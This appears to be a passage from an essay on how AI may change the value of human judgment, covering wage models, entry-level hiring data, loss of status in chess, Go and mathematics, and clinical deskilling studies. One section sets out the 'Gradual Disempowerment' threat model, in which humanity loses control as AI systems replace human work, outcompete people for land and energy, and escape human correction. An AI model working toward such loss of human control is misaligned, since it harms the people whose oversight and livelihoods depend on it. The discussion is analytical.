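Pay also depends on how scarce a skill is. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) treats a job as a bundle of tasks that one person has to perform, some needing expertise and some not. Anyone who can't do the hardest task can't have the job. If a machine takes over the simple tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise on average, so fewer people qualify for it and pay rises. If the machine takes over the hardest tasks, more people can do what remains, so pay falls, though employment may grow.

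Computers took over routine work from both American bookkeeping clerks and inventory clerks, with opposite effects:

| Occupation | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

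Automation took over bookkeeping clerks' routine recording of transactions and left them the problems that required specialised knowledge. It took over the expert part of inventory clerks' work, such as computing prices and compiling inventories, and left them the counting and stocking. Exposure to AI is therefore a poor guide to pay, because pay can move in opposite directions in two equally exposed jobs.

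The same pattern appears across about 300 occupations. Relative pay fell in jobs where routine tasks had been the expert part of the work and rose where they had been the simple part. The evidence on employment is weaker. In the test that used routine tasks, the effect was significant only after Autor and Thompson dropped four occupations with extreme job losses.

Their measure of expertise is also rough. They score a task as more expert if its description uses words that are rare in ordinary writing and typical of one subject. This lets them score thousands of tasks without asking anyone's opinion, and the scores predict pay. But putting inspection stickers on cars scores as highly expert, and managing in-house communication courses as very inexpert. The measure may miss judgment in particular, because people often describe judgment in everyday words, such as "decide which ward to close."

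Judgment will raise someone's pay only if it is the hard part of the job that remains after AI takes over the rest. If AI takes over a doctor's notes and forms, the remaining work is more expert. If AI takes over diagnosis, and the remaining work is to discuss the options kindly and find out what the patient wants, many nurses could do it, and so could plenty of people with no medical training. Medicine would still need human judgment, but doctors might not earn much from it. Goal-setting is especially hard to turn into a profession, since everyone has goals without needing a qualification.

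Autor and Thompson assume that automation moves from less expert tasks to more expert ones, and that some generic tasks always need people. Under these assumptions, automating the simpler parts of an expert job raises its pay. Once machines can also do its hardest task, pay drops at once to what people earn in jobs that anyone can do. A profession's pay could therefore peak just before AI masters the judgment that is its hardest task.

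### The cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect AI to acquire most of what Agrawal and colleagues call judgment. They think people will be needed for verification instead. A manager who can recognise good work may have time to check one AI agent, but not a hundred. Her time would limit how much of the agents' work anybody could trust, however good her judgment was.

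In simplified form, their two costs are:

- cost of automating a task = difficulty of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)
- cost of checking it = reviewer's wage × time until mistakes show / reviewer's experience

If computing power grows tenfold and knowledge doubles, the cost of automating a task falls by 95%, but the cost of checking stays the same. A compiler reports an error in code within milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to show. Experienced reviewers can often see trouble coming sooner, but they also earn higher wages. If a reviewer with twice the experience charges three times as much, the check becomes more expensive.

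Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that AI can do more cheaply than people, minus the share that people can afford to check. Suppose AI can do 70% of tasks more cheaply and people can afford to check 40%. The gap is 30 percentage points, so for at least 30% of tasks, a firm could use AI but could not afford to check the work. If AI's share rises to 90% and nothing else changes, that minimum rises to 50%.

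Comparing the two costs gives four kinds of work, shown here with possible examples:

| | People can afford to check it | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| **AI does it cheaply** | Safe industrial zone: a short piece of code | Runaway risk zone: a thirty-year investment plan |
| **AI does it expensively or not at all** | Human artisan zone: fitting a kitchen | Pure tacit zone: building trust within a team |

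In the safe industrial zone, pay for doing the work falls towards the cost of computing, no matter how long people trained to do it. Catalini and colleagues expect money to move to those who check AI's work or accept liability for it. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Murray quotes Catalini's prediction that profits will go to companies that "understand the risks and can underwrite them".

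But firms won't necessarily pay for checks that society needs. Suppose a check costs $80 and would prevent an expected $150 of harm, but the firm would bear only $30 of that harm. The firm saves money by skipping the check, and customers or strangers bear the other $120. If a court would make the firm pay for all of the harm, the firm would pay for the check. How much people earn by verifying work therefore depends on liability law as well as on how hard the work is to verify, which is why Catalini and colleagues want the law to make firms bear the risks they create.

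They also think human review is unstable, even where firms do pay for it. AI takes over the junior work that used to teach people to review well. Meanwhile, senior reviewers' corrections become training data for systems that will need less review, a problem they call the codifier's curse. Each expert may have good reason to provide the data anyway, since a colleague's corrections would train the system just as well.

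The weakest part of the model is its assumption that checking stays expensive. Computing power makes automation cheaper in the first formula but doesn't appear in the second, so the widening gap is partly built in. AI can make some checking much cheaper. For example, software checked the whole Riemann proof, and AI auditors caught mistakes in theorem statements that experts had already reviewed.

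Catalini and colleagues reply that AI systems checking each other may share blind spots, though this doesn't apply to a proof checker. They also reclassify any check that a machine can measure, such as a software test, as ordinary execution, so only checks that nobody can yet measure count as human verification. Verification therefore stays human by definition, but this leaves open how much of it there will be. They acknowledge that better tools for observing AI systems could lower the cost of checking, and they recommend investing in such tools.

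Reviewers may not earn more even if checking is the most expensive step. Suppose a task costs $100 to do and $50 to check, so checking is a third of the total. If AI does the task for $1, checking becomes 98% of the total, but the reviewer still gets $50. If AI tools then cut the cost of a check to $5, checking is still 83% of the total, but reviewers as a group earn less unless firms order at least ten times as many checks.

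### Wage ceilings

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) considers what happens if machines can do all work. Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing. Restrepo also assumes that the supply of computing grows without limit.

Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Work is a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it unless its price rises without limit. Producing energy and advancing science are likely examples. Work is supplementary if the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it, as may be true of hospitality or the arts. Judgment falls into both kinds, since Restrepo lists decision making as a possible bottleneck and the work of judges as possibly supplementary. In the long run, AI does every kind of bottleneck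 work, sometimes alongside people, but people alone may do some of the supplementary work.

Restrepo accepts that people may go on working even if AI is better at everything, but shows that this doesn't let their wages grow with the economy. This answers an objection many economists would raise, that people always have a comparative advantage in something, so they should do whatever they are least bad at and trade with AI.

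Suppose a person takes an hour either to write a report or to give a counselling session. An AI needs one unit of computing for the report and four for the session, and a unit costs $5. An hour of human work therefore saves $5 of computing if spent on the report and $20 if spent on counselling, so people have a comparative advantage in counselling. While computing is scarce, people do all the counselling and AI writes the reports. As computing grows, AI writes more reports, but the number of counselling hours stays the same. If counselling is a bottleneck, using AI for it eventually becomes worthwhile too. From then on, no counsellor can charge more than $20 an hour, because clients could buy the same session from an AI for that price.

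The counsellors keep their comparative advantage and their jobs, but the $20 stays the same however rich the economy becomes. If counselling is supplementary and there are plenty of counsellors, competition might push their pay down to $15. Their jobs could then survive because nobody would bother to automate such low-paid work.

Labour's share of income therefore tends to zero, even if wages go up. In the following invented economy, people's work is equivalent to 100 units of computing once AGI arrives, and each unit produces one unit of output:

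| Stage | Units of computing | Total output | Total wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 0 | 60 | 60 | 100% |
| Early | 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Later | 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Much later | 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Total wages rise from 60 to 100 because workers could have withdrawn into a zone without AGI and produced what they did before. In a competitive market, they will do so unless they earn at least as much outside it. This protects workers as a group but not each worker, and some skills could lose most of their value. The protection also requires that human skill and computing be the only scarce resources. If the zone needs land, its workers have to outbid data centre owners for it.

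Labour's share may take a long time to fall to zero. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain, and about 10²¹ for all the world's computers. On those figures, eight billion brains would have between 80,000 and 8 million times as much computing power as the computers. Labour's share could fall much sooner than this suggests, since copying people's work may take far less computing than copying their brains. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, mistakenly gives 10¹⁸ as the combined power of all human brains, which makes people's share of computing power look negligible already.

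Wages might also rise well above the ceiling before they fall to it. If AI can't yet counsel anyone, but the rest of the economy is booming and needs counselling, counsellors might earn $60 an hour. As soon as AI can do the same work for $20, their pay would drop to $20. Restrepo expects sudden changes like this if progress depends on new AI abilities, and a smoother path if it depends on building enough computers.

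### Objections to the ceiling

In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) challenge Restrepo's model, partly by questioning whether AI can replace every kind of work. Restrepo argues that enough computing could make up for a missing human touch, since few people would insist on a human therapist if they could have a superhuman team available at all times. Thompson and colleagues give the counterexample of sport, where the audience pays to see human beings struggle. No amount of computing would replace the athletes, so computing can't cap their pay.

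Human judges and mediators might be protected as athletes are, if people care who decides as well as what is decided. But sport is also a warning, because large audiences watch a few stars and most people who play earn nothing from it. Thompson and colleagues concede that the economy could grow without automating such work, so the exception may matter to the people who do it without changing the overall result.

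They also question how Restrepo treats demand. In the model, people who become richer buy more of everything in the same proportions, but in practice they spend a growing share of their income on services such as health care, education and entertainment. If people prefer to get some of those services from other people, spending on human work could grow with the economy. Some people may also value work for its own sake, and full automation would take it away from them.

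Other objections make the outlook for workers worse. Restrepo shows that workers as a group gain compared with an economy without automation, but today's economy is already partly automated, and Thompson and colleagues doubt that workers would gain compared with today. Minerals and other scarce inputs could limit growth. The owners of AI might also become powerful enough to pay workers less than their work is worth.

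Finally, computing may not keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Thompson and colleagues report that annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% around the turn of the century to 4% in 2015–2018. They also argue that some abilities might need enormous amounts of computing, citing the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, on which the best AI score in August 2025 was 16%. That example is now outdated, since GPT-6 Astra scores 95.0%. The limits of chip manufacturing are still a good reason to doubt that computing can grow indefinitely, but they may take effect only after AI has learned to do most work.

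### What the models assume about judgment

The disagreement about what judgment will earn comes down largely to whether machines can acquire it:

| Model | Can AI take over judgment? | What happens to the value of human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | Not at first, but it may learn by watching people | Rises for spotting hidden costs and falls for spotting hidden opportunities, until AI can predict it |
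| Autor and Thompson | Yes, once automation climbs high enough | Pay rises while judgment is the expert part that remains, then drops |
| Catalini and colleagues | Yes, wherever someone can measure the result | Pay moves to checking and liability, while reviewers help to train their replacements |
| Restrepo | Yes, with enough computing | Pay can't exceed the cost of the computing that would do the same work |

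None of these models shows that judgment will stay beyond machines. The more hopeful results assume it, so they can't be evidence for it. In 2018 it was reasonable to write that no machine could work out what a result is worth to someone. A language model can now ask the singer about her life and career and suggest which operation she would prefer, and researchers could measure how often she agrees after thinking it over. For now, Restrepo's assumption goes too far the other way, since none of the leading AI models that Epoch tried on its own office work met the standard for an employee.

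The models can all be right at different times. People's judgment could gain value while AI is good only at prediction, then lose it as AI learns to predict their judgments too. So if people with good judgment earn more over the next few years, that would fit both the optimistic and the pessimistic models. To tell them apart, we would need to know whether using AI still requires those people's judgment or whether AI is about to learn it from them.

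## Jobs, status and political power after the cognitive advantage is lost

Most office workers still have their jobs, and the clearest change since language models spread is that American employers are hiring fewer young people. The bigger losses many people fear, of whole professions and of political influence, are still predictions. But machines have already overtaken people in a few fields, and those fields give some idea of what people lose besides pay.

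### Fewer first jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, summarise its main finding that the US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the shortfall to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. Employment can fall without layoffs when employers don't replace people who retire or leave.

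The 1.5 million figure is a shortfall against a trend line, and a trend based on different years would give a different number. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. AI is a more likely cause of a smaller change in job advertisements. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed across the economy as a whole.

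*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records on between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, and ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with or do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, while employment in the other three fifths grew by 10%. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81), compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Young workers left or lost exposed jobs less often than before, so the gap comes from reduced hiring.

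Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all of this. Among the youngest workers, the most exposed fifth of occupations did 18 percentage points worse than the least exposed. Adjusting for how many graduates each occupation employs halves the difference to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, which is no longer statistically significant. It is unclear from these data whether something other than AI has hurt young graduates, or whether AI has hurt them because it is good at what universities teach. The pattern is also stronger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

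Danish researchers can test the link to AI more directly, because they know which workplaces adopted it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, from software developers to teachers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT came out. Two years on, they found no effect on earnings or hours and ruled out average effects larger than 2%. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day and said they saved a lot of time. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other work, and some took on new tasks such as checking the AI's output.

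Young Danes' share of jobs has also fallen in several occupations exposed to AI, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots cut young staff no more than others. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that adoption could account for at most 0.14 percentage points of a 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of jobs. They suspect the cause is the wider economy, or employers who stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later.

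The Danish and American results conflict less than they seem to. The Danish paper appeared in March 2026, but its data end in December 2024, and the American gap has widened considerably since. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also warn that comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can miss some effects. For example, a firm might freeze hiring before it adopts AI, or lose business to a competitor that already uses it. AI has probably begun to reduce entry-level hiring in the US, though nobody can yet say by how much. There is no sign that it has reduced overall employment. In the ADP sample, employment grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

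### Whether employers are paying for judgment

If cheap intelligence makes judgment more valuable, experienced people should be doing better than beginners. In American software development they are. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do the job*, reports figures from a study by the Burning Glass Institute and the nonprofit Girls Who Code:

| Software developers | Early 2022 | Early 2026 |
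|---|---|---|
| Advertisements asking for two years' experience or less | 19.3% | 14.1% |
| Advertisements asking for ten years or more | 10.7% | 15.9% |
| Median advertised pay, entry level | about $95,000 | about $114,000 |
| Median advertised pay, senior | $137,000 | $173,000 |

Employers seem to want experience more than they used to, but Lichtenberg goes too far in writing that they have stopped hiring people to learn on the job. One advertisement in seven still asks for two years' experience or less, and beginners' advertised pay has risen by a fifth. Shrinidhi Rao, who worked on the study, accepts that technology companies hired too many people in 2021 and 2022, but doubts that this explains a decline that also affects paralegals and marketing assistants.

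Experience isn't the same as judgment, though. Senior staff also have contacts, authority and knowledge of how the firm works. A firm that wants to spend less on wages will often find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people, which protects older workers whether or not they have good judgment.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have somewhat better evidence. They use records of how people use Claude to separate occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly helps a person do it. Employment of young workers fell where AI does the task. Where it helps, employment was flat or rising, and workers over 40 gained slightly. Employment of experienced workers also grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, while young workers lost jobs in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge. These results are what one would expect if judgment were gaining value, but they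 also fit the early stages of Autor and Thompson's model, in which experts' pay rises until the machine learns the expert part of the work.

Employers say they want judgment. PwC, a consultancy, analysed more than a billion job advertisements and found that AI-exposed entry-level jobs asking for skills such as leadership and critical judgment grew by 35% between 2019 and 2025, while comparable jobs that didn't ask for them shrank by 10%. "Employers are changing what they ask for in entry-level roles," PwC's Dan Priest says in Lichtenberg (2026), *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization'*. But employers can easily ask for judgment in an advertisement, and the advertisements don't show whether the people they hired had it. In July, Margondai and colleagues still described the shift in human work towards judgment and checking as barely visible in labour-market data.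 The August payroll figures make it a little more visible, but only if age is a fair stand-in for judgment.

Someone also has to pay for beginners to become experienced. Harker (2026), in *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along*, describes AI as having cut a subsidy for training. Routine work used to cover part of beginners' wages while they learned, and a firm that gives this work to AI would have to pay for the learning separately. Each firm would rather hire people another firm has trained.

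### What forecasters expect

Predictions about jobs range from upheaval to almost no change. Humlum and Vestergaard contrast two from 2025. Dario Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft predicted that AI would automate "most, if not all" white-collar tasks within 18 months. Gilman (2026) disagrees with Suleyman in *How To Future-Proof Your Career In The Age Of AI*, and expects the most valued workers to be those who can find what matters in large amounts of AI output and get others to trust it.

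Amodei's forecast runs to 2030. Hiring has moved in the direction he predicted, but by far less than half. Suleyman's forecast is about tasks, and a job can survive the automation of most of its tasks if a person still has to do the rest.

In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect the US economy to create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, but they estimate that about 11 million workers (range 6 to 16 million) may have to change occupation. Only about one in seven of these workers could do so with little or no retraining, partly because roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential. This limits how far good judgment can protect a worker who has to move, since an office manager with 20 years of experience and good judgment would still need a nursing qualification to become a nurse.

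### Chess, Go and a hobby that closed

Work gives people standing as well as money, and they can lose that standing even if their income is safe. Optimists usually cite chess. By the end of 2022, 25 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the largest chess website had 100 million members. Professionals train with programs that would easily beat them, and audiences follow games with a computer's assessment on the screen.

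Go has a more mixed history. Lee Sedol, one of its greatest players, lost 4–1 to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016. He retired three years later, saying that even the best human player would now face an opponent he couldn't defeat. Most professionals kept playing, although humans had lost the status of being the best at the game. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals had played since 1950 and found that their decisions became better and more original after AlphaGo.

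Decomp.dev tracked volunteers' progress in rebuilding the source code of video games from the finished programs, which could take a team years. In October 2026 the site announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work, as 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*.

The difference probably lies in what people wanted from the activity. A chess game between two programs doesn't replace one between two people, because the point is the contest. Rebuilt source code is equally useful whoever wrote it, so once an AI agent can produce it, a volunteer's work no longer brings the goal much closer. Hobbyists could still do it by hand for pleasure, as people solve crosswords, but they would lose the satisfaction of making something others had been waiting for. Chess authorities can also ban computers from tournaments and search players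 for hidden devices, while the organizers of an open online project can hardly tell whether a contributor used AI.

By this reasoning, chess is a poor guide to most professions, since few people hire a lawyer because they enjoy watching a person work on a contract.

Mathematics resembles both. Engineers and other mathematicians can use a theorem no matter who proved it, and in that respect research is like rebuilding source code. But mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true. The mathematician William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that their real product is human understanding. He had seen a field shrink without it. In the 1970s he proved so many results about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers, that others left the field, thinking he would soon finish it, though important questions remained. He later put more effort into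 explaining his ideas so that others could build on them.

If a single brilliant colleague could empty a field, AI could do so on a larger scale. Thurston's experience also suggests a remedy, rewarding people for making results understandable as well as for proving them first. Mathematicians could accept Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis without reading it, which would leave such people plenty of explaining to do. Contests such as the mathematics olympiads for school pupils will probably survive, as chess has. Researchers whose standing depends on being the first to solve a problem are in a harder position, and AI may well become better at explaining proofs too.

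### Whether people pay more for human work

People value a thing more if they believe a person made it. In *Humans versus AI* (Bellaiche and colleagues, 2023), participants saw AI-made pictures labelled at random as the work of a person or of AI. They rated the pictures labelled as human work higher for beauty, depth and worth.

The preference for human work depends on the label, however. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, asked ordinary readers to tell AI poems from those of famous poets. The readers were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and generally preferred the AI poems unless they knew AI had written them. Human writers could therefore charge more only if buyers could trust the label, and sellers of AI work would have a reason to fake it.

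Both experiments also measured ratings rather than purchases, and both concern art, where many people care about the artist. Someone with a suspected tumour, by contrast, mostly wants the right diagnosis. Demand for human judgment should fall less where the person is part of the service, as in comforting the bereaved or settling a family quarrel. Even there, it may support few jobs. If one client in ten insisted on a human adviser at any price and the rest switched to AI, a profession of 100,000 advisers would shrink to 10,000, assuming each kept the same workload.

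### How people could lose power gradually

Political power doesn't depend on wages alone, but people who do necessary work have a way of making others listen. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI seizing it. They make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
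2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because none of them can run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces human work and thought, people will have less influence of either sort.
4. Where a system already rewards things that harm people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Power in one system brings power in the others. A company that grows rich by replacing workers, for example, can lobby for laws that help it replace more.
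6. If all of these systems drift away from human interests together, people may permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events. In the worst case they could not even meet their basic needs.

The dependence on human work is the most original part of the argument, and it has some historical support. Governments have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. In 1918, after a war that had required millions of soldiers and munitions workers, Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and to many women. In October 1989, when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against East Germany's government, the security forces did not fire on them, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. A government that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with machines would have less reason to make concessions like Britain's, and its machines might fire on a crowd like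 the one in Leipzig.

Kulveit and colleagues' closest existing parallel to a state that doesn't need its people is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue. Its rulers don't need to tax their citizens much, and they can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. But Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy, perhaps because it was one before it found any, and political scientists disagree about how often oil causes autocracy. Oil states also still need human soldiers and officials, so they don't show what a state would do if it needed nobody.

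Companies depend on people in a similar way. Consumer spending is about 70% of the US economy, and workers receive about 60% of national income. Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people earn that money by working. If labour's share of income fell towards zero, as in Restrepo's model, firms would have less reason to make what workers want.

People can lose jobs and political power to AI without anyone intending it. A company that insists on human decisions may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defences may fear a rival that automates. Expectations alone can weaken people's position, because firms and students invest less in skills they think AI will soon have. If some Danish employers did stop hiring in anticipation of AI, that would be a small example.

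In the milder outcome, people are richer than today but have little say in what happens. In the extreme outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy. That would require every correction to fail, in many countries, for a long time, so the sixth claim is much less certain than the second and third. None of this has happened yet, and there is no sign in the payroll figures that employers can do without people in general.

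### Votes, ownership and loyal machines

Retired people are the best counterexample to the idea that governments listen only to those they need. They do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in countries whose governments still depend on workers and soldiers, most of whom have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Kulveit and colleagues also expect that elections could continue but matter less if politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and even what the law is. Still, voting gives people influence that doesn't depend on their being useful, as long as somebody will enforce the result against a government that loses.

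People who no longer earn wages could live on a share of AI's profits. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help balance the budget. Voters could respond to such a cut at the next election, but the dividend would still depend on political support. According to Irwin and Brown, Gene Sperling, an adviser to three US presidents, would rather use the gains from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services, because workers with several job offers can demand better conditions. Such jobs would help both people who want work and services that need staff. But workers would have less leverage over a government that had created the jobs as a favour and could do without the work.

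If everyone had an AI that faithfully served their interests, it would help them understand laws, negotiate and organise. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each system loyal is not enough, because a loyal AI serves its user within a competition that the user didn't design. Suppose a manager wants to keep her staff and asks her AI how the firm can survive. It may truthfully answer that she has to replace them with AI, because her competitors have replaced theirs. People who can afford more computing would also have more capable AIs acting for them.

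Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' theory leaves out resistance to society's slide towards catastrophe. They describe many ways in which losses of influence reinforce each other but hardly any that would slow the process. Jedlička thinks that people will organise, take sides and perhaps come into serious conflict over AI, possibly well before it can do everything they fear. Similarly, people who believe a bank will fail can start a run on it while it is still sound.

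This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as the default, but conflict doesn't guarantee that people win. Kulveit and colleagues answer that economic power can weaken political and cultural resistance to it. The outcome may depend on timing. A general strike is a serious threat only while the economy needs workers, so early resistance provoked by exaggerated fears could achieve more than well-founded resistance that comes later.

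### What good judgment could and couldn't soften

Good judgment helps an individual worker as long as employers need people to direct and check AI. But improving everyone's judgment wouldn't protect everyone's job, because judgment can't create those posts. Suppose a firm replaces 20 analysts and one reviewer with AI and two reviewers. Even if all 20 analysts had judgment as good as the reviewer's, 19 of the 21 people would still lose their jobs, and competition for the two posts would push down the pay.

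People may find it easier to keep status than jobs, because they can decide together which activities to reserve for themselves. Chess players did this by banning computer help in tournaments, and mathematicians could honour those who explain a proof. But a community that admires such work can't make outsiders need it when a machine does it better.

Good political judgment would matter most while people still have bargaining power. Voters and legislators could then give the public a stake in AI companies, or require human consent for any use of force against citizens. They would have to act before the danger was obvious, when doing so would look expensive and perhaps unnecessary. A country that acted alone might also fall behind its rivals, however good its judgment, unless they agreed to similar limits. If people waited until governments and firms no longer needed them, they might understand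 what had gone wrong but have no means of changing it.

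## Whether people can keep and improve their judgment

The argument's fifth premise is that people can cultivate wisdom fast enough. For individuals, this means keeping their judgment while machines do more of the work that exercises it, and improving it through training.

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes three ways AI can damage a professional's abilities. Deskilling is the loss of a skill the person already has. Never-skilling is the failure to develop a skill because AI does the work that would have taught it. Mis-skilling is learning something false from the AI's mistakes. Most public discussion is about deskilling, but most of the randomised trials test whether people learn less when AI helps them, so the trials bear more on never-skilling.

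### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics began using such a system on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after this change. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

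Budzyń and colleagues did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, so something other than AI may have changed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the two groups of patients differed and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can affect how much they find. The later patients were slightly younger, which should have lowered the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should have raised it. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex.

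Margondai and colleagues add that a loss of skill would not easily explain why other measures did not fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it looks. The number of adenomas per patient fell by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is close to the 21% fall in the main measure. This fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.071), probably because the count varies a lot between patients. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, stayed the same, but they are so rare that the study could have missed a fall of a third.

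A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.) They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
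|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after AI than before it. A lasting drop as large as the Polish one would fall outside the margin of error for both groups, as far as polyps and adenomas can be compared. The result is less certain for the less experienced doctors, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

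Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off. An earlier eye-tracking study found that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when AI is on. Perhaps the Polish doctors had lost the habit of searching but could still recognise an adenoma they looked at. A habit is easier to recover than a skill, but patients seen on a day without AI could still be harmed.

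Other evidence is mostly reassuring but thin. In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, discussed in the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, detection without AI did not decline. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI did better work later, but they studied only six doctors. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) published a letter under the same title as the Polish study. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant their work to generate hypotheses, but many people cite it as if it were conclusive.

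### Pilots, calculators and satellite navigation

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that this was true even of those who said they seldom practised. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Their performance on these tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was flying.

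The researchers had no scores from before the pilots began to rely on automation, so some pilots may never have been good at these tasks. But the pattern weakens the argument that people can leave routine work to machines and contribute judgment. The pilots kept their skills of hand and eye but were weak at noticing that something was wrong and working out what to do about it, which are the tasks a human supervisor is there to do.

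Older technologies provide the main evidence on the other side. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, as showing that calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills, but the reviews' findings are narrower. In the later review, by Aimee Ellington in 2003, skills improved when pupils could also use calculators in the test. When they couldn't, the results were mixed, although calculators did no harm. In the earlier review, by Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart in 1986, calculators helped in most school years but seemed to hold back basic skills in the fourth grade, when many children are still learning written arithmetic. Calculators apparently do most harm to people who have not yet learned to do the calculations themselves.

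Margondai and colleagues also cite an analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used digital technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. This counts against the idea that screens generally impair thinking. But people whose memory is starting to fail may stop using computers, which would explain at least part of the difference. In research on satellite navigation, by contrast, people who used it more had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years, though the researchers retested only 13 people.

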